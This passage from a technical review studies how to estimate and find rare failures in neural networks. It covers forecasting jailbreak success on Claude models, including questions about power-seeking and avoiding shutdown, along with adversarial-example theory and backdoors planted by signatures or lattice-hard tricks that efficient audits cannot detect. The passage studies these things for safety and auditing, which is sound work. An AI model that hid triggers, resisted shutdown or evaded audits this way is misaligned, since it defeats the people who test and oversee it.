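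The forecast depends on how the largest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries. Suppose the riskiest query in a typical hundred has a probability of 10⁻⁸, and the riskiest in a typical thousand has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved from −8 to −4. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest of 10,000 will have a probability of 10⁻², and the riskiest of 100,000 will have 10⁻¹. Developers could then forecast a serious problem at 100,000 queries from a test of 1,000 that showed no failure.

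Extreme value theory, the statistics of a sample's largest values, gives some reason to expect this pattern. The team computes a score −log(−log p) for each query's elicitation probability p. Using the ten highest scores, they fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher, then extend the line to make the forecast.

They tested it on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. Most of the forecasts concerned the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation to calculate. Forecasts that used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the risk of the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were that close 86% of the time. The average error was 1.7 on a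 base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50, compared with a factor of about 250 for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. The simpler method also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they falsely reassure developers.

In a smaller experiment that came closer to real use, the team sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a key term for the substance. Three times in four, they correctly forecast whether at least one query would succeed more than half the time. In another experiment, they gave a Claude model many different job descriptions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. When no job description in the small test had made the bad answer more likely than not, the forecast of that answer's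 highest probability was off by 0.14 on average, only slightly better than the simpler method's 0.18.

Many small risks can also add up. If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%. Jones and colleagues found that this total risk can be high in their data even when no individual query often produces a harmful answer. A tester who insisted on an input that reliably makes the model fail would miss this risk.

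### Estimating without running the model

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has kept working on methods that need no failing input. It set out that aim in 2024 in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*. In 2025 it settled on the more concrete goal of understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling can, which it describes in *Competing with sampling*. In the long-term plan that ARC presents in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, developers would estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and train it until the estimate is acceptably low.

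The clearest success so far is for networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) approximates a network's average output without running it on any input. The method starts with a Gaussian distribution of inputs and calculates, layer by layer, how the weights transform it. Each unit in a wide random network adds up many small contributions, so its values are nearly Gaussian too. The method tracks the units' means and covariances, plus higher-order cumulants, which describe how the values depart from a Gaussian.

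To test it on rare events, they estimated the probability that an output unit's value exceeds 3 in networks 256 units wide with four hidden layers. The method used about as much computation as 5,695 samples. For probabilities around two in a million, a hundred times too small for that many samples to detect reliably, its typical error was under 30%. Sampling with the same amount of computation has a typical error of about 1,000%, worse than guessing zero. The method outperformed every alternative they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times below that detection limit.

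These networks haven't learned anything, so their outputs can't be failures in any practical sense. Training also creates structure that the method ignores. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that some higher-order departures from the bell curve may matter much more in a trained network, and that an estimator would need extra guidance about which ones to track. The group compares its result to the first step of a proof by induction and expects the next step to be much harder. The method can beat sampling on rare events, but no one can yet use it to estimate a language model's failure rate.

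### Who chooses the inputs

A failure rate holds only for a particular distribution of inputs, and developers rarely know what distribution their model will receive in use. They can allow for some uncertainty by assuming that no input is more than K times as likely in use as it was in testing. The failure rate in use is then at most K times the rate in testing. After 3,000 tests without a failure, setting K = 100 raises the upper bound from 0.1% to 10%, which is valid but not very reassuring.

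Small changes to the inputs can have large effects on a network's accuracy, so a rate measured on one kind of input may not hold for another. Ford and colleagues tested an ImageNet network on images with strong Gaussian noise. It classified 57% of them correctly, but only 10% when the same images were saved as JPEG files, although people can hardly see the difference. Adversarial training, which reduced errors on noisy images, lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on images with very low contrast from about 86% to 55%.

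Attackers make the problem worse because they choose their inputs. An attacker who knows one failing input can send it every time, so no finite K covers the change. A specially trained opponent beat KataGo by using a weakness that ordinary users had apparently never exploited. Jones and colleagues assume that attackers draw their queries from a fixed distribution and don't learn from the model's replies, so their forecasts apply much better to careless misuse than to determined misuse.

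Randomized smoothing answers this objection within its radius, because the certificate covers every change up to that size, including the worst one. It does not help against an attacker who rotates the picture or puts a sticker on a stop sign, since both usually change the pixel values by far more than the certified distance. An argument that goes beyond the radius has to cover a larger set of inputs, and the people making it must specify that set.

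The tail of the distribution may also behave differently from the part a tester can see. Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, while popular models answer billions of queries. They fit their line to the ten riskiest queries in the test. Suppose one query in a million contains a phrase that always causes a failure, and all the others are nearly harmless. A test of 1,000 queries will miss the phrase 99.9% of the time, and the line will then reflect only the nearly harmless queries. A deployment of a million queries would still have a 63% chance of at least one failure.

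Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. This is why he prefers methods that examine the model's internals to methods that only watch its outputs. But even a perfect estimator can catch such a failure only if the input distribution includes the trigger. A model might misbehave only when its input contains the prime factors of some huge number that nobody has factored. Any distribution a tester can write down today gives those factors a negligible probability, so the correct estimate of the failure rate would be practically zero until someone publishes them.

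## Whether real data meet the theorems' assumptions

The geometric theorems of 2018 apply to data that are spread through the space of possible inputs. Photographs may fill too little of that space for the theorems to guarantee anything about them. Several teams have tested this by measuring samples of real images.

### Enlarged digits

Networks for large photographs are easier to fool than networks for small digits. To test whether the number of pixels is the cause, Shafahi and colleagues replaced each pixel of an MNIST digit with a b × b block of identical pixels. With b = 2, an image of 784 values becomes one of 3,136, and all ℓ2 distances between images double. The researchers proved that the limit on robustness also grows by a factor of b. If changes of size ε defeat every possible classifier on a given share of the original digits, changes of size bε defeat every possible classifier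 on the same share of the enlarged ones, and vice versa.

The extra pixels don't help an attacker, because a classifier for the enlarged digits can average each block back into one pixel and then use a classifier for the originals. Averaging shrinks any change by a factor of at least b, so an attack of size bε on the enlarged image becomes an attack of size at most ε on the original.

In experiments by Shafahi and colleagues, ordinary networks became easier to fool as the digit images grew. With adversarial training, however, the size of a successful attack doubled each time the image width doubled, from 28 to 56 to 112 pixels, as the theorem predicts. The ordinary networks' fragility on large digits therefore came from their training. The researchers also compared the 56 × 56 digits with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have nearly as many values per image (3,072 versus 3,136) and the same number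 of classes, and found the CIFAR-10 networks far easier to fool. They attributed this at least partly to the photographs, which are more varied and so less densely packed, though a comparison of trained networks can't separate a limit in the data from a weakness in the training.

### Searching for errors that barely expand

The claim that photographs are concentrated applies to every set of them. For example, every set holding at least 5% of photographs must have an ε-expansion that holds nearly all of them. A single set that holds 5% and expands to, say, 6% would refute the claim, while supporting it requires reasoning about sets that nobody has examined.

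In *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019), Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues searched MNIST and CIFAR-10 for the set with the smallest ε-expansion among sets as large as a classifier's error set. The classifier's adversarial risk can't be lower than the size of that expansion. Their search covered ℓ∞ changes.

1. Rank the training images by how close their 50th-nearest neighbour is, to find the densely packed ones.
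2. Group the densest images into clusters and enclose each cluster in a box.
3. Treat everything outside the boxes as the error set.
4. Adjust the number of images in the clusters until the error set is just large enough, then measure the set and its expansion on separate test images.

The test images matter because a flexible enough set can fit around the training images and so seem to expand very little. When the team tried sets defined by neural networks, the results on the training images did not hold on the test images.

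An error set found for CIFAR-10 contained 5.9% of test images, and 18.1% were either in the set or could be moved into it by changing each pixel value by at most 8/255, a common ℓ∞ limit in attack experiments. A classifier with exactly those errors would still be right on about 82% of images under attack. But this is a mild test of the theorems, because they guarantee little for ℓ∞ changes of that size even when images are spread evenly over the cube of possible pixel values.

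The ℓ2 results are more informative. A set containing 5.12% of CIFAR-10 test images grew to only 6.56% when expanded to include every test image within an ℓ2 distance of 0.98. If the images were spread evenly over the cube, any set of that size would grow to at least 79%, by the isoperimetric inequality that Shafahi and colleagues used.

Brightness helps explain the difference. An ℓ2 change of 0.98 alters the average brightness of a CIFAR-10 image by at most 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the image's 3,072 values were independent and evenly spread over that scale, 0.018 would be more than three standard deviations of average brightness. Real photographs vary much more in brightness, from night scenes to snow, so the same change barely alters which ones are among the darkest 5%.

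Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, searched among half-spaces, which are simpler sets. A half-space contains every image for which some weighted sum of pixel values falls below a threshold. An exact formula gives the distance from any image to a half-space, so the expansion is easy to measure. The team started with the directions in which the images vary most, adjusted the weights, and kept the half-space that expanded least.

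They checked the method on Gaussian noise in 784 dimensions, where the right answer is known from theory. If every value can change by one standard deviation, the slowest-expanding set that holds half the noise grows to hold 84.13% of it. Their method found a set that grew to 84.18%, while the earlier method found none that grew to less than 100%. A failed search for a slowly expanding set is therefore weak evidence that the data are concentrated, much as a failed attack is weak evidence that a model is safe.

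The next table compares the sets from both searches with robust networks of the time.

| Images and allowed change | Search | Error set, before and after expansion | Trained network's errors, without and with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 | Boxes, 2019 | 1.35%, 8.28% | 1.20%, 10.70% (2018) |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 | Half-spaces, 2021 | 1.25%, 1.75% | 1.20%, 10.70% (2018) |
| MNIST, ℓ2 1.5 | Balls, 2019 | 1.08%, 2.12% | 1.00%, 20.00% (2019) |
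| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Boxes, 2019 | 14.22%, 29.21% | 12.70%, 52.96% (2018) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Half-spaces, 2021 | 5.22%, 6.28% | about 8%, 34% (2021) |

In 2019, the MNIST network in the first row seemed close to the limit for its error rate. Two years later, a better search showed that the limit was much further away. For CIFAR-10, the half-space raised the estimated robust accuracy that concentration allows from about 82% to almost 94%, and a classifier with 5% errors can't exceed 95% in any case. Prescott and colleagues concluded that concentration is not an important cause of adversarial examples on these data.

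That conclusion is well supported for the distances they tested. But nobody has built the classifiers these sets define. Each would give the correct label everywhere outside its set and a wrong label inside it, so writing one down would require already knowing every correct label. The sets prove that the geometry of the images doesn't rule out a robust classifier with that error rate, though training one may still be hard or impossible.

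### Errors where people disagree

In *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, Zhang and Evans (2021) compared networks with their own estimate of the limit, and the 2021 CIFAR-10 network in the table was the best of these. They objected that the earlier searches allow errors that no sensible classifier would make. If two classes form two Gaussian clusters, for example, the slowest-expanding error set is the end of one cluster farthest from the other. Almost any method classifies points there correctly, and real classifiers make most of their mistakes near the boundary between the classes.

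They therefore required the error set to consist of images that people find ambiguous. An image's *label uncertainty* is 1, minus the share of people who chose the official label, plus the share who chose the most popular other label. If 90% of people see a cat, 10% see a dog and the official label is "cat", the uncertainty is 0.2. A score of 1 means another label is just as popular as the official one, and a score near 2 means the official label is probably wrong. They took the answers from CIFAR-10H, a dataset of human labels for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The average uncertainty was below 0.1 for all test images but between 0.17 and 0.23 for those that the leading robust networks got wrong.

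Searching only among sets with an average uncertainty of at least 0.17 gave an estimated limit of about 82% for a classifier with 8% errors under ℓ∞ changes of 8/255, compared with about 90% without that requirement. The best network reached 66%. If the estimate is right, ambiguous images account for more of the gap than concentration does, but 16 points remain unexplained.

Zhang and Evans's evidence doesn't support their claim that 82% is the most anyone can hope for from such a classifier. Finding a set with an 18% expansion proves that no larger expansion is forced, but a better search might find a set with a smaller expansion, as had already happened with the 2019 estimate. The 82% figure also applies only to classifiers whose errors are as ambiguous as those of current networks, and a better classifier might make different errors.

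Their measure does have a practical use. One robust network was right on 59.5% of images under attack. When it could decline to answer on the 2% that people found most ambiguous, its accuracy on the rest rose to 60.4%, close to the 60.7% maximum for any choice of 2%.

### How little space a class must fill

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, asked what the data must be like if a robust classifier exists. They scaled the inputs to fit in a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. Suppose a classifier is wrong, or an ℓ2 change of at most ε can make it wrong, on at most a share δ of the data. Then at least one class must be localized, with at least 1 − δ of its probability in a region of volume at most C·e^(−nε), where C is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to that class.

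1. For at least one class, a share of 1 − δ or more must be safe, meaning that the classifier labels each point correctly and so does every point within ε of it.
2. Let A be the region with that class's label and S the safe part of it. Every point within ε of S is still in A.
3. By the Brunn–Minkowski theorem, which relates the volume of a region to the volume of its expansion, the nth root of A's volume is at least the nth root of S's volume plus ε times the nth root of the ball's volume.
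4. Since A fits inside the ball, S can fill at most (1 − ε)ⁿ of A, which is less than e^(−nε).

With n = 3,072 and ε = 0.01, the safe region fills at most about four parts in a hundred trillion of A. This condition is easy to meet because the theorem assumes that changes of size ε never push the data out of the ball. All the data must then lie within 1 − ε of the centre, in a smaller ball that fills only (1 − ε)ⁿ of the full one. So any data that satisfy the assumption are already localized to this degree, with the volume of the whole ball as C, whether or not a robust classifier exists.

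Localization alone doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because all the classes could be packed into the same tiny region, where even an accurate classifier might not exist. Pal and colleagues therefore add a condition on separation. If each class puts at least 1 − δ of its probability in its own set and at most γ within 2ε of the other classes' sets, then some classifier has a robust error rate of at most δ + γ. This classifier gives each class's label to everything within ε of that class's set, except where two sets come too close.

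In one example on the sphere that Shafahi and colleagues studied, one class lies within a distance of 0.1 of a fixed point, and its density rises without limit towards that point. The other class covers the rest of the sphere evenly. A flat cut around the patch separates the two classes robustly. The 2018 theorem is still correct, but it guarantees nothing about the first class because its conclusion depends on a maximum density, which that class doesn't have.

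### Localization at higher resolution

Most of these measurements used images of 32 × 32 pixels or smaller. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues started from large images and shrank them, so that they could vary the resolution while keeping the subjects the same. They used three datasets:

- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 images from 10 AI image generators, and the task is to tell which generator made each one.

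To measure localization, they rotated the axes to match the directions in which a class varies and found the smallest box along those axes that held all the class's images. If the box has volume V in n dimensions, the localization exponent is λ = −ln(V)/n. The geometric mean of the box's side lengths is then e^(−λ), which is 0.45 for λ = 0.80 and 0.054 for λ = 2.91. The averages over each dataset's classes were as follows.

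| Image size | VegSeed | Food-30 | ResynthDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.28 |
| 48 × 48 | 1.34 | 1.17 | 1.66 |
| 64 × 64 | 1.82 | 1.53 | 2.02 |
| 96 × 96 | 2.91 | 2.27 | 2.70 |

A colour image of 96 × 96 pixels has 27,648 values. At λ = 2.91, the box fills about 10^(−34,900) of the cube, so the class must be at least 10^(34,900) times denser in places than an even spread. Consider an ℓ2 change of 1.7, which alters a typical value by 0.01. With that density, the cube theorem's upper limit on the safe share of the class is a number with almost 35,000 digits. A share can't exceed 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing until the change reaches about 160. Opposite corners of the cube are 166 apart, and two random points in it are about 68 apart.

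The exact value of λ is much less certain than this makes it seem. A box in 27,648 dimensions has zero volume unless it is fitted to more than 27,648 images, and each VegSeed class has only 300. The team therefore made about 100 altered copies of each photograph by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing it. They describe these copies as a numerical device, not a fair sample of the class. The copies give about ten images per dimension at 32 × 32 but barely more than one at 96 × 96. Having so few images per dimension makes the box too thin in the directions in which the images vary least, so part of the rise in λ is an artefact. For independent Gaussian data, standard random-matrix formulas give an error of about 0.03 at 32 × 32 and 0.4 at 96 × 96. The error could be larger for copies of the same 300 photographs.

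The box may also miss much of the class. Even if the axes had been fixed in advance, a new image would fall outside the range of 30,000 earlier ones on about two of the 27,648 axes. But doubling every side of the box lowers λ by only 0.69, and the cube theorem would still be empty at any realistic size of change. The conclusion that these images are far too localized for the theorem is therefore much better supported than the exact figure of 2.91.

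High localization is also weak evidence that the classes are far apart. A box around random samples of the whole VegSeed dataset had an exponent of 2.31 at 96 × 96, so most of the localization is common to all the seeds. Neighbouring pixels in a sharp photograph are nearly equal, so such photographs leave most of the cube empty whatever they show. In the extreme case of the enlarged digits, identical pixels reduce the volume to zero but don't make the digits any easier to classify robustly.

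### Why larger images were still easier to attack

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues then trained 192 networks on the three datasets at four resolutions, from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400. They used four network designs, each with ordinary training, adversarial training, JPEG compression or noise removal. They then used a gradient attack to search for the smallest change to each image that would fool each network. The table gives the size of change that was enough to fool the most robust network at each resolution on 90% of images. Size is the root mean square change across the pixel values, in brightness levels out of 255.

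| Dataset | Any wrong label, 64 × 64 | Any wrong label, 400 × 400 | A chosen wrong label, 64 × 64 | A chosen wrong label, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.6 | 1.7 | 13 | 2.5 |
| Food-30 | 4.5 | 1.9 | 8.5 | 3.1 |
| ResynthDB | 2.2 | 0.45 | 4.0 | 0.91 |

Attacks needed a smaller change per pixel at higher resolution, although the localization results had removed the theorems' explanation for this. But the total ℓ2 distance increased, from 2.9 to 4.6 for VegSeed, because larger images have more pixels to change.

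The team leaves open whether the cause is geometry, the data or the networks. The argument about enlarged digits suggests that the data don't make the trend inevitable. A classifier for 400 × 400 photographs could first shrink them to 64 × 64 by averaging nearby pixels, and then use a network trained on images shrunk the same way. Averaging never increases the root-mean-square change, so this classifier would be at least as hard to fool, by that measure, as the small network. It would lose some accuracy on unaltered images, because the networks for smaller images were typically less accurate. The large networks are probably fragile partly because they use fine detail that is missing from the smaller images.

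On average, making a network give one particular wrong answer took a change about 1.5 to 2 times as large as making it give any wrong answer. For the hardest target label, the ratio was between 1.7 and 2.5. The extra change needed per pixel shrank as resolution rose, although the ratio for ResynthDB went back up at 400 × 400.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also proved a theorem that predicts only a small extra distance for reaching a chosen label. If every label covers at least a share V₀ of the cube, the additional ℓ2 distance is about √(ln(1/V₀)/π), whatever the number of pixels. When V₀ is a thousandth, that is about 1.5. But this theorem has the same density term as the one by Shafahi and colleagues, so it guarantees nothing for classes as localized as these. The experiments agree with the theorem's prediction but don't show that its explanation is right.

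### Separate classes and human vision

A robust classifier can exist only if the classes are also far enough apart. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the ℓ∞ distance between the closest images with different labels, after removing a few duplicates with conflicting labels and some very noisy pictures. In the CIFAR-10 training set the distance was 0.212, almost seven times the usual attack size of 0.031. For a subset of ImageNet, it was 0.18 and the usual attack size was only 0.005. The ratio was also about seven for MNIST and about three for photographs of house numbers, where one duplicated image with two labels would have made the distance zero if it had not been removed.

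If images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier that gives each input the label of the closest class is perfectly accurate and withstands any change smaller than r. An image changed by less than r is still within r of its own class and more than r from every other. For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, more than three times the usual attack size.

This proof requires knowing where every possible image of each class lies. A training set contains only some of them, and a new photograph of a cat may be far from every cat photograph in it. Large ℓ∞ distances are also common, since two photographs are far apart if they differ strongly at a single pixel. Yang and colleagues accept that their measurements don't prove that the full classes are separate, but point out that close pairs must be rare if none appeared in the test sets. They found that the most robust training methods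 did much better on training images than on new ones, and concluded that the methods were at fault rather than the data.

Networks may also fail because they are too small. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) prove that a classifier which fits noisy training data with about as many parameters as examples must have boundaries close to typical inputs. Keeping the boundaries far away takes on the order of the number of examples times the number of input dimensions, or about 150 million parameters for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Their theorem still assumes that the data are concentrated, which the searches above make doubtful for CIFAR-10. They suggest that if images lie on a lower-dimensional surface inside the cube, the calculation should use the dimension of that surface, which would reduce the number of parameters needed.

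People are the usual example of a robust classifier. Pal and colleagues describe human vision as very good, though imperfect, at resisting small ℓ2 changes to natural images. This is good evidence that a classifier of photographs doesn't have to be fragile. It is weaker as a measurement of how robust human vision is, because people supply the labels that define the right answers, and attackers can't follow the gradient of a person's visual system as they do with a network.

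*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) accepts that human vision proves robust classifiers exist, but warns that this doesn't mean a learner can find one from data. It describes a family of tasks in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and a simple learner always finds a perfectly accurate one. For example, each input might contain 100 large numbers, each +1 or −1, and one small number whose sign is the label. A learner soon discovers the small number, but an attacker can flip its sign with a tiny change. The large numbers are too big to flip and also determine the label, so a classifier that used them would be robust. But they determine it by an arbitrary rule with no pattern, and a learner would have to see most of the 2^100 combinations to learn it, far more than any realistic dataset could contain.

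## Whether a failure that exists can be found

A failure can exist without anyone being able to find it, just as there can be a robust classifier that nobody is able to learn. A failure that attackers can't find does little harm to a model's users, but an auditor with the same tools can't find it either. The danger is greatest when only one party knows where the failure is, such as a developer who put it there.

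### Search problems that always have a solution

Any ten different two-digit numbers have 1,023 non-empty subsets, but no subset adds up to more than 945, so two subsets must have the same sum. A computer can find such a pair instantly by trying every subset. The same argument works for 100 numbers of 28 digits, which have about 1.27 × 10^30 subsets and sums below 10^30. Anyone can still check a proposed pair by adding, but trying every subset would take too long.

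In 1991, Nimrod Megiddo and Christos Papadimitriou named the class of search problems like this one TFNP. Every instance of a TFNP problem has a solution, and a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Papadimitriou later defined PPP, the part of TFNP in which the pigeonhole principle guarantees a solution. In its basic problem, the solver is given a circuit C that maps n-bit strings to n-bit strings, and must find either a string that C maps to all zeros or two different strings with the same output. If no string maps to all zeros, there are 2^n inputs but at most 2^n − 1 outputs, so two inputs must have the same output.

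A fast method for this problem would break a lot of cryptography. Let π be a one-way permutation, a function that rearranges the n-bit strings and is easy to compute but hard to reverse. To find the x for which π(x) = y, let C compute π and then flip every output bit where y has a 1. C never gives two strings the same output, because π doesn't, so the only solution is the string that C turns into all zeros, which is x. Finding a collision in a hash function such as SHA-256 is also a pigeonhole problem.

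Nobody has proved that any TFNP problem is hard, since such a proof would also show that P does not equal NP. Researchers often argue that a problem is hard by showing that it is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Megiddo and Papadimitriou showed that an NP-hard problem in TFNP would imply that NP equals coNP, which few researchers believe, so this approach is unlikely to work for TFNP. The evidence that some guaranteed solutions are hard to find therefore comes mainly from cryptographers' failure to find them.

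Adversarial examples only partly fit TFNP, which requires a solution in every case, because the isoperimetric theorems guarantee a failure near almost every input but not all. Also, a computer can check that a model is wrong only if it can compute the right answer. Still, hash functions are enough to show that a proof of existence does not by itself limit how long a search will take.

### From an existence proof to an attack

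*Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) turns a concentration theorem into a polynomial-time attack that finds failures. The attack applies when the n coordinates of an input are independent, distance is the number of coordinates changed, and the model already fails on some fixed share of inputs, such as 1%. It goes through the coordinates in order.

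1. Keep the coordinates already dealt with and fill in the rest at random, many times over. The share of these completed inputs on which the model fails is an estimate of the chance of ending at a failure.
2. Estimate how each possible value of the next coordinate would change that chance.
3. If one value would raise the chance by more than a set threshold, or the present value would lower it by more than that, switch to the best value. Otherwise leave the coordinate alone.
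4. Move on to the next coordinate.

Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, each black or white by a coin toss, and a model fails when at most 4,884 are black, which happens about 1% of the time. Making the first pixel white raises the chance of failure only from 1% to about 1.03%, but making the first 460 pixels white raises it to about 99%. About half of those pixels were already white, so the attack changes about 230 pixels, or 2.3% of the image.

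The attack needs few changes because the chance of failure must end at 0 or 1, since a finished input either is a failure or isn't. Each change raises the chance noticeably, so only a limited number can be made before it gets close to 1. The coordinates left alone move the chance up or down by small random amounts, which rarely add up to enough to bring it down to 0. With a threshold proportional to 1/√n, the number of changes is proportional to √n, as in the existence theorem.

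*Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) improved the attack by measuring each gain as a ratio instead of a difference. If the model's error rate is e and the attack may fail on a share δ of inputs, the attack needs on the order of √(n·ln(1/(eδ))) changes, which is essentially the best any attacker could do. The method also works when the error rate shrinks as n grows, as long as it shrinks no faster than one over a power of n.

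Neither attack relies on an unproved assumption about computation or needs to see inside the model, but both need many samples. To notice the chance of failure rising from 1% to 1.03%, an attacker has to test more than 100,000 completed inputs for each estimate. At the error rate of 10⁻²⁰ that Gilmer and colleagues estimated for one of their sphere networks, the samples would contain no failures and the attack couldn't start. The attack therefore works only on models whose failures random sampling would uncover anyway, though it can find a failure close to a given input.

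The assumptions fit photographs poorly, because neighbouring pixels are far from independent and an image completed with random pixels usually has no right answer to check the model's answer against. They fit training data much better, because developers often treat examples as independent draws. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's method finds the kind of correctly labelled replacements that the 2018 theorem on training sets only proved to exist, and it chooses each one without seeing the later examples. But every estimate requires training the model many times on randomly completed datasets, so attacking a large model would take too much computation to be practical.

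### Why random changes miss nearby failures

A simpler test is to change an input at random many times and see whether the answer changes. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) explain in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* why this can miss failures that are close to the input and easy to find by other methods. In high dimensions, a random change is almost at right angles to any given direction, including the direction of the nearest failure.

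Suppose a colour image of 150,528 pixel values lies 0.5 from a flat boundary, beyond which the model is wrong. A random change of length 20 typically moves the image only about 20/√150,528, or 0.05, towards or away from the boundary. Crossing it would take a movement 9.7 standard deviations from average, which happens about once or twice in 10^22 tries. Random changes therefore almost never reveal the failure, even when they are 40 times longer than necessary, but an attacker who follows the gradient can cross the boundary in one short step.

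More random testing does little to rule out a nearby failure. After a million random changes of length 20 with no failure, the rule of three puts the failure rate under such changes below three in a million. If the boundary is flat, the nearest failure is then at least 0.23 away. A billion tests without a failure would raise that distance only to 0.30. Sutton and colleagues also tested trained image networks and found that even large random noise didn't cause the failures that small, deliberate changes did. They conclude that adding noise is an inefficient way to detect adversarial examples or to train networks to resist them.

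These failures are hard to find only for someone who searches at random. Cryptography offers a way to hide failures from every efficient search.

### A task that is robust only against limited attackers

In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) build a classifier that has adversarial examples close to its inputs, but no polynomial-time attacker can find them. They start with an ordinary task and an accurate but easily fooled classifier. Their method uses digital signatures, which are strings that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check.

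1. Attach to each input x a short signature of x.
2. Have the new classifier check the signature first. If it is invalid, the classifier rejects the input as tampered with.
3. If the signature is valid, have the new classifier give the old one's answer.

An attacker who changes x to a nearby x′ that fools the old classifier also needs a signature for x′. With unlimited computing power, the attacker can find one by trying every signature, and because signatures are short, the forged input is still close enough to the original to count as an adversarial example. An attacker with limited computing power can't forge the signature, so the risk under attack stays at the old classifier's ordinary error rate.

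This version has a gap, because the learner needs a public key that isn't part of the examples. Garg and colleagues therefore create a new pair of keys for every input and attach the public key to it. An attacker could then substitute their own key, so the team encodes the public key with an error-correcting code. Replacing it then requires changing too much of the input to count as a small change.

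For uses where a classifier can't refuse to answer, the team built a second task with only two labels. Limited attackers almost never succeed on it, but unlimited ones make the classifier wrong about half the time, which is no better than guessing. The team also proved, conversely, that if limited attackers do worse than unlimited ones against any classifier, and a computer can efficiently generate the task's inputs, then NP must contain problems that are hard in typical cases as well as in the worst case.

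Both tasks are artificial, as the team accepts. Signatures stop an attacker from altering an image after someone has signed it, but a camera would also sign a picture of a stop sign covered in stickers. The result shows that hard computations can in principle hide failures. It gives no reason to think that the failures of ordinary image networks are hidden this way, and the success of gradient attacks shows that many aren't.

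Computational limits can also hinder the defender. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) describes a task for which a robust classifier exists and a modest number of examples contain enough information to identify it. A simple linear method learns to classify ordinary inputs accurately, but any algorithm that uses only statistical queries (approximate averages over the data) needs exponentially many steps to learn to classify robustly. Most standard methods, including gradient descent, are of this kind. The proof needs no unproved assumption, but it doesn't cover methods that examine individual examples in other ways.

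### Planted failures that no efficient tester can detect

Companies often pay someone else to train a model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows two kinds of construction that let a dishonest trainer plant a failure near every input and keep the key to it.

The first works for any classifier and again uses signatures. The altered model checks whether minor details of its input, such as the last bits of some pixel values, form a valid signature of the rest. If they do, the model gives whatever answer the trainer chose. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. Finding an input on which the two models differ would require forging a signature, so no efficient tester who can only run the models will find such an input. Even a tester who has recorded some inputs with valid signatures can't make new ones. But a tester who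 reads the model's code could notice the signature check.

Inspecting the code, the weights and the training data does not reveal the second construction. One version uses a method called random Fourier features. The model computes many waves of the form cos(2π(g·x + b)), each with its own random vector g and number b, and learns how much weight to give each wave. An honest trainer draws every g from a Gaussian distribution. A dishonest trainer does everything else the same way, but picks a small secret vector s and draws each g so that g·s is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to any input then shifts every wave by half a cycle, which reverses the sign of every cosine and therefore the model's answer.

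Detecting the trick means telling these vectors from truly Gaussian ones, a problem called continuous learning with errors (CLWE). An efficient solution to CLWE would also solve problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, that researchers believe are hard even for quantum computers. A similar construction for a simple kind of random ReLU network relies instead on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the task of detecting a faint pattern confined to a few coordinates. In the Fourier version, unlike the signature version, anyone who sees an input before and after the trainer alters it can subtract one from the other and learn s.

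This result means that no efficient audit can accept every honestly trained model of this kind and reject the ones with planted failures, because it can't distinguish them. A cautious certification method can still avoid mistakes by refusing to certify either. The theorem assumes that the trainer planted the failure on purpose, so it doesn't show that ordinary training produces failures as well hidden as these.

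A user may be able to remove a planted failure without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows how to do this for tasks whose correct answers have a known mathematical form. Suppose the correct label for a string of bits is "odd" or "even", depending on the number of 1s in a fixed group of positions that the user doesn't know. To classify a string x, the user draws a random string r, flips the bits of x wherever r has a 1, and runs the model on both r and the altered x. The label of x is "odd" if the two answers differ and "even" if they agree.

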